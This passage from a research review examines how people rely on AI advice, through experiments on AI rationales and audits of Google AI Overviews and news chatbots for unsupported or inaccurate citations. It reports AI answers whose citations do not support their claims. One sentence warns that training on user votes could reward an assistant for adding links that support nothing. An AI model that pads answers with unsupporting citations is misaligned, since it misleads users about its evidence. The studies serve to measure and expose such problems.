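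If both changes occurred, the rationales made participants more likely to reject proposals in general, like a shift in the criterion *c* in signal detection theory. Whether that is harmful depends on the task. Rejecting a good proposal in an early round eliminates it, whereas accepting a weak one only takes up some of a judge's time. A fraud investigator might welcome the same shift.

All three versions report that adding the rationale to the recommendation increased compliance but did not improve decisions. A larger panel would make the finding more secure, since four experts can easily disagree about which proposals are promising.

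### Reading the explanation instead of the case

According to a passage Wright quotes from the 2026 paper, rationales worked by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". The evidence in the earlier version is mixed. Participants who clicked more on the page were more likely to overrule GPT-4 when it rejected a proposal on a factual criterion and gave its reasons, but more likely to agree with it when it rejected one on a matter of judgement without giving reasons. The researchers suggest that people without a rationale looked through the proposal to find what was wrong with it, while people given one felt no need to. But clicks are a rough sign of attention, and participants who already disagreed with GPT-4 may have clicked around for grounds to overrule it.

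*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to study people with expertise in nurse scheduling as they worked with a prototype that recommended changes to a shift plan, with and without explanations. When explanations were present, participants looked more at them and less at the plan itself. The researchers conclude that reading the explanation replaced independent checking.

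Despite this, participants accepted about as many recommendations with explanations as without them, and were no more confident in their decisions. Several said in interviews that explanations made them more willing to act on the AI's advice, but questionnaire scores for trust did not rise significantly. A scheduler who spends less time on the plan isn't necessarily checking it less well, if a good explanation lets them go straight to the two shifts that need attention.

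### Analysts who adopted an AI's preferences

Specialists can also adopt an AI's arguments without noticing. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom*, asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, to analyse data with an AI coding agent. According to Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), the practitioners evaluated an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and had to decide, for instance, whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs.

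Both options were defensible for every decision. A coin flip determined which one the agent favoured, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. Participants didn't know this. On the four analytical decisions, they chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The coin flips for these four decisions alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations on whether to continue the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

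The experiment had no wrong answers, so it doesn't measure overreliance. In a single analysis, following a reasonable suggestion between two equally good options does no harm. But these experts nearly always followed the agent's suggestions, even though its arguments gave no information about which option was better. The agent always argued for its suggestion, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the argument from that of the suggestion.

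When participants explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Professionals' own reports of how much an explanation affected them can therefore miss its influence, which is a problem for any study that relies on those reports.

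### Written cases and planted errors

Most of these experiments used written cases or single images. Participants in Jabbour and colleagues' study could not examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, as a hospital doctor who doubts a diagnosis can. Their careless answers also harmed no patients. Doctors at work have more reason to check and more ways to do it, but they also face interruptions and tiredness, so it is hard to say whether they would catch more errors or fewer.

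Researchers also plant far more errors than a usable product would make. Half of the AI predictions in the JAMA experiment came from the biased model. Doctors, like lay users, might accept a larger share of wrong advice from a system that rarely makes mistakes.

Specialists are expensive to recruit, and small samples can miss effects that matter. The JAMA experiment had 457 participants, but the confidence interval for how much heat maps helped with biased predictions was still about 10 percentage points wide. With a third as many participants and the same design, it would be about 17 points wide. The skin experiment had 153 physicians, about a third as many, and split them between several kinds of help. Even if explanations made no significant difference to such a group, they could still have a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

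Doctors find out what happened to some of their patients, but research by Vinas, Blanco and Matute, published in PLOS Digital Health, suggests that this may not correct misplaced trust. According to Khusainov's (2026) report in the Russian medical news outlet Medical Insider, 223 doctors took part in two online experiments in which they treated fictional patients with a new drug for a rare disease. An AI system classified each patient as more or less likely to respond. After each decision, the doctors learned whether the patient had recovered.

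Doctors often kept following the AI's classifications even though patients' recoveries showed that the classifications were wrong. In one experiment, they did not recognise that the drug had no effect. Patients can recover without treatment, so a doctor would have had to compare recovery rates across many patients to see the error. The disease was also invented, so the doctors had little knowledge of their own with which to check the AI.

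## Audits and usage data from deployed AI search and chat

In an experiment, researchers decide how often the AI is wrong and what evidence it shows. Researchers audit products on the market to learn how often they give wrong or unsupported answers. They collect real answers and check them against the cited sources. Other researchers study whether users open those sources and how much they say they trust the answers.

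### How an audit works

An auditor first splits an answer into single factual claims that make sense on their own. "It works within 30 minutes and is safe for children" becomes two claims, each naming the medicine. The auditor then opens every page the answer cites and decides for each claim whether any of them supports it. Language models now do most of this work, and people check a sample of the results.

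Auditors still have to judge separately whether a claim is true. Suppose the answer cites the manufacturer's website for its claim that the medicine works in 30 minutes. If the website gives that figure but clinical trials found that the medicine takes an hour to work, an auditor who reads only the cited page would pass a false claim. The auditor would also fail a true claim if the trials found 30 minutes but the website doesn't mention timing.

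Liu, Zhang and Liang had human judges evaluate four AI search products, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, in an early audit of this kind, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). Citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. The products whose answers people found more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations, although four products are too few to establish a pattern.

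### One claim in nine

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) is a much larger audit of the summaries that Google places above its search results. Petrova (2026) covered it for the news site PsyPost on 2 November, in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*. The researchers sent Google 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and 7,583 of them produced an overview. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, extracted 98,020 checkable claims and compared them with the full text of the cited pages.

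| Label | Example of a claim | What the cited pages contained | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* | The same statement | 84.6% |
| Vague | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m. | The previous year's end time and the usual length | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film | 2023 on one page, 2024 on another | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | Artemis II orbits the Moon | A flight around the Moon without entering orbit | 2.7% |
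| Omitted | Coachella tickets are available on AXS | Other ticket sellers, but not AXS | 7.0% |

The last three rows add up to 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. An average overview contained about 13 claims, and 58% of overviews had at least one that the cited pages did not support. PsyPost's headline accurately describes these as claims that "aren't backed by their cited sources". Some of them may still be true. For example, Coachella may well sell its tickets on AXS, but the researchers did not check whether it does.

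The 11.0% rate could be too high. The researchers did not read cited pages on social media and video sites such as YouTube and Facebook. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also caused false alarms, because the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

Xu and colleagues count "vague" claims as supported, and counting them as failures would raise the rate to 15.4%. In the Oscars example, the overview applied last year's end time to this year, which is probably harmless, but the same kind of error could be harmful if an assistant applied an adult dose to a child.

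The model's verdicts seem reliable, since they matched those of human annotators in 98 of 100 sampled cases. But when extracting claims, the model missed about a sixth of the facts in a sample of overviews. The searches came from a list of trending topics, and half were about sports, so the result may not apply to the questions people ask about their health or money.

Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited websites was largely unrelated to the share of supported claims. A user who recognises a respected newspaper in a link but doesn't open it therefore learns very little about whether the source contains the claim.

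### More accurate answers with less support

Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, audited the same product for the *New York Times* and checked whether the answers were correct as well as whether their sources supported them. It used questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the audit covered 4,326 searches in two rounds, in October 2025, when AI Overviews ran on Gemini 2, and in February 2026, after Google had moved them to Gemini 3.

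In the February round, 91% of overviews gave the correct answer, but only 39% were correct and had support for every claim. Roughly half of all overviews therefore gave the correct answer but included a claim that the sources did not support. Accuracy had improved since October, but support had become worse. Among correct answers, the share that users could not verify from the links rose from 37% to 56%.

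In most of these mismatches, the answer is right but the evidence is poor, the reverse of the medicine example. Oumi does not report how many wrong answers had full support, but they can't make up more than 9% of overviews, because only 9% were wrong.

Oumi found support for 67% of individual claims, compared with 89% in Xu and colleagues' audit a month or two later. The audits used different questions and different evidence. Oumi compared each claim with the short passages that Google's links highlight, while Xu and colleagues used the whole page. A claim can therefore fail Oumi's test because its support is elsewhere on the page. The rest of the page can also undermine a passage that seems to support a claim, as the guideline's opening page does in the medicine example.

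Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models score about the same on a corrected version of the test. That addresses the errors but not whether the questions resemble real searches. Oumi also has an interest in showing that its checking tool finds problems, and it describes a hand check of only 25 overviews.

### Health answers

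Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, come closest to testing whether well-supported answers are also good answers. Between 16 and 18 September 2026, they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with doctors' lists of what a good response should and should not contain. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of the questions.

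An open-source version of Oumi's tool found support for only 47.1% of the cited statements it could check. The tool was stricter than the human coders, and correcting for this raised the researchers' estimate to 56.7% (95% interval, 45% to 69%). One overview advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages contained that advice. Another fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation. Overviews with no sources were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

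These figures are far worse than Xu and colleagues' result for health, where the cited pages supported 94.8% of claims. But that result comes from only 74 overviews, which answered trending searches. The HealthBench questions average 44 words, and many include personal details that no web page is likely to cover. The two audits also used different checking tools. A support rate for AI Overviews is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which questions were asked and how the claims were checked.

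Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade each overview against the doctors' list. Overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of the points for completeness. Among overviews for which the doctors had named a specific wrong or harmful statement to avoid, 22.2% made at least one such statement.

Overviews with better support did not score higher (the correlation between support and score was 0.01), and overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. In the probability argument, *a* and *b* would be nearly equal, so a user who opened the links and found that they supported the answer would have learned almost nothing about whether the answer was good.

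That conclusion is probably too strong. The tool could check only three or four statements per overview on average, and it disagreed with human coders on about a fifth of them, so a real but modest relationship could easily have gone undetected. On shorter questions, the correlation was slightly positive (0.06). The accuracy score is also an odd measure of truth, because 89% of the lost points were for omissions, which good support for the included statements can't fix. A better test would record whether each statement is true and whether its source supports it.

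Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may write an answer mostly from what it learned in training and then look for pages that support it. Alternatively, the cited pages may be out of date. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Chatbots and the news

Journalists have done similar checks on chatbots. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 responses, using questions that included "How factually accurate is this response?" and "Are the claims in the response supported by the source the assistant provides?"

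Forty-five percent of responses had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by accuracy problems (20%). Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its responses, compared with 24% or less for each of the other three assistants.

The study doesn't report how many inaccurate responses were well sourced, but its totals put an upper limit on the share. Only 45% of responses had any significant problem, so at least 6% must have had significant problems with both sourcing and accuracy. At most 14% therefore had a significant accuracy problem without a significant sourcing problem, while at least 11% had a significant sourcing problem without a significant accuracy problem.

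A real source can mislead. For example, when asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a joke from a satirical Radio France programme as fact. GopherCite had made the same kind of mistake with Red Bull's slogan. Gemini's link also led to an unrelated video from a British newspaper, so a user who followed it would not have learned that the claim came from a joke.

The broadcasters have a stake in the result, because they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. They also told the assistants to use the broadcasters' sources where possible, which may have produced some of the sourcing problems. In the BBC's results, the share of responses with significant problems fell from 51% in its first test, published in February 2025, to 37%. The products have changed a lot since then, but people still use the figures in debates about regulation, and Advanced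 Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cited them in July.

Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar, of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, set a narrower task in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025). They gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses, so users had little warning of its errors from its tone. Because the task was to identify the source, the test can't show how often a sound source accompanies a wrong answer.

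### How often people open the sources

Users could catch many of these faults by opening the links, but they rarely do. Chapekis and Lieb, of the Pew Research Center, analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 (*Google Users Are Less Likely to Click on Links*). When a search page had an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary in 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in 8%. They clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

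Searches that produce AI summaries tend to differ from those that don't, so the summaries may not have caused the whole difference in clicks on ordinary results. A randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, which Xu and colleagues cite, gives better evidence of cause. In it, AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%, and users were no more satisfied with their searches.

A click rate of 1% is far lower than the rates in the laboratory experiments. It makes *k* about 0.01 in the formula *b* = *b*₀(1 − *ke*), so even if every check exposed the fault, *b* would fall only from, say, 0.90 to 0.89. This is a rough estimate, because people can also check an answer by clicking an ordinary result or asking someone, and many searches, such as for the kick-off time of a football match, don't need checking. A parent looking up a dose may check more often, but an average over all searches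 would hide that.

People say they click through much more often than this. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025* surveyed people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. Among those who had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week, a third said they always or often "click through to the source of the information", and 28% said they rarely or never do.

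The Reuters Institute's survey figures are hard to reconcile with web-tracking data such as Pew's, though the Institute calls them broadly in line. In the survey, 8% of people said they *always* click through. If they did, and saw as many summaries as everyone else, their clicks alone would bring the click-through rate to at least 8% of visits. People probably remember the times they clicked and forget the many times they read the summary and moved on.

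Survey figures also depend on who is included. According to The Decoder, the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that only 4% of respondents in 27 markets said they always or often click from chatbots to original sources. Press Gazette gives 42% from the same research. The 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, while the 42% is a share of those who use chatbots for news. The two figures are consistent because about 10% of people use chatbots for news, and 42% of 10% is roughly 4%.

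### Votes for answers with more citations

Users seem to like having citations even when they don't open them. Search Arena, a public website, lets people put a question to two anonymous AI search systems and vote for the better answer. In *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues analysed about 12,000 of these votes and found that people tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims attached to them.

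The voters chose their own questions, which makes this more realistic than most experiments. But the researchers didn't add or remove citations from the same answer, so voters may have partly preferred other qualities of the systems that cite more. Voters were also choosing the better of two answers, not judging whether it was true. Seeing answers side by side can exaggerate a preference, and random citations barely raised trust when Ding and colleagues' participants rated answers one at a time.

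A company that trained its assistant on such votes could end up rewarding it for adding links, whether or not they supported anything.

### What people say about trust

The Reuters Institute's 2025 survey asked people who had seen AI search answers, "Generally speaking, do you trust or distrust these answers?" Half said they trusted them and 20% distrusted them. A year later, *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) summarised a new round in nine countries, in which 75% of people who used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers. Many people see search summaries without asking for them, whereas the 2026 group had chosen to use AI, so the two figures do not show that trust rose by half.

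In the UK, the gap between surveys is even larger. BBC research published with the 2025 broadcasters' audit found that just over a third of adults completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of information. In 2026 figures reported by Press Gazette, just 6% of people in the UK said they trusted answers from AI chatbots. Trust is unlikely to have fallen that far within a year in which use grew quickly. Respondents probably see summarizing information as an easier and safer task than answering questions.

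People may also rely on AI answers without thinking them especially reliable. In the 2026 survey, 64% gave faster and easier answers as a reason for using AI, and only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. Someone who wants a quick answer has little reason to spend two minutes checking it, which fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' view that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit.

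In the 2025 survey, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they always or often click through, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them, which goes against the idea that trust replaces checking. The Reuters Institute suggests that people may click to read more about the topic rather than to verify the answer, or that clicking builds trust when the source matches the answer. The 2026 research gives some support to the second explanation. Among chatbot users who click through, 44% said they did so to verify facts and 43% to check the source. A simpler explanation is that people who distrust AI summaries scroll past them and never reach the links. These figures are all self-reported, and the browsing data give good reason to doubt what people say about their clicking.

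### Connecting errors with users

Even if 9% of answers are wrong and people open the links 1% of the time, these results don't show that people believe nearly all of the wrong answers. The auditors took their questions from test sets and lists of trending topics, and no users were involved. Pew recorded what people clicked without checking whether the summary was right. The Reuters Institute asked about AI answers in general, and a person who trusts them in general may still have rejected the one about Artemis II.

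These data don't show what happens when a particular person reads a particular wrong answer. Researchers could find out by recording the AI overviews that volunteers see in their own searches, checking whether each is true and supported by its linked sources, and asking some of the volunteers soon afterwards what they believed and did. They could also show some volunteers the same overviews without the links, to measure whether the links made wrong answers more believable.

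With 9% of answers wrong and a click in 1% of visits, such a study would need about 111,000 overviews to include 100 in which someone opened a source beneath a wrong answer. Researchers could record fewer by focusing on subjects where errors are common or people check more often, such as medicines for children.
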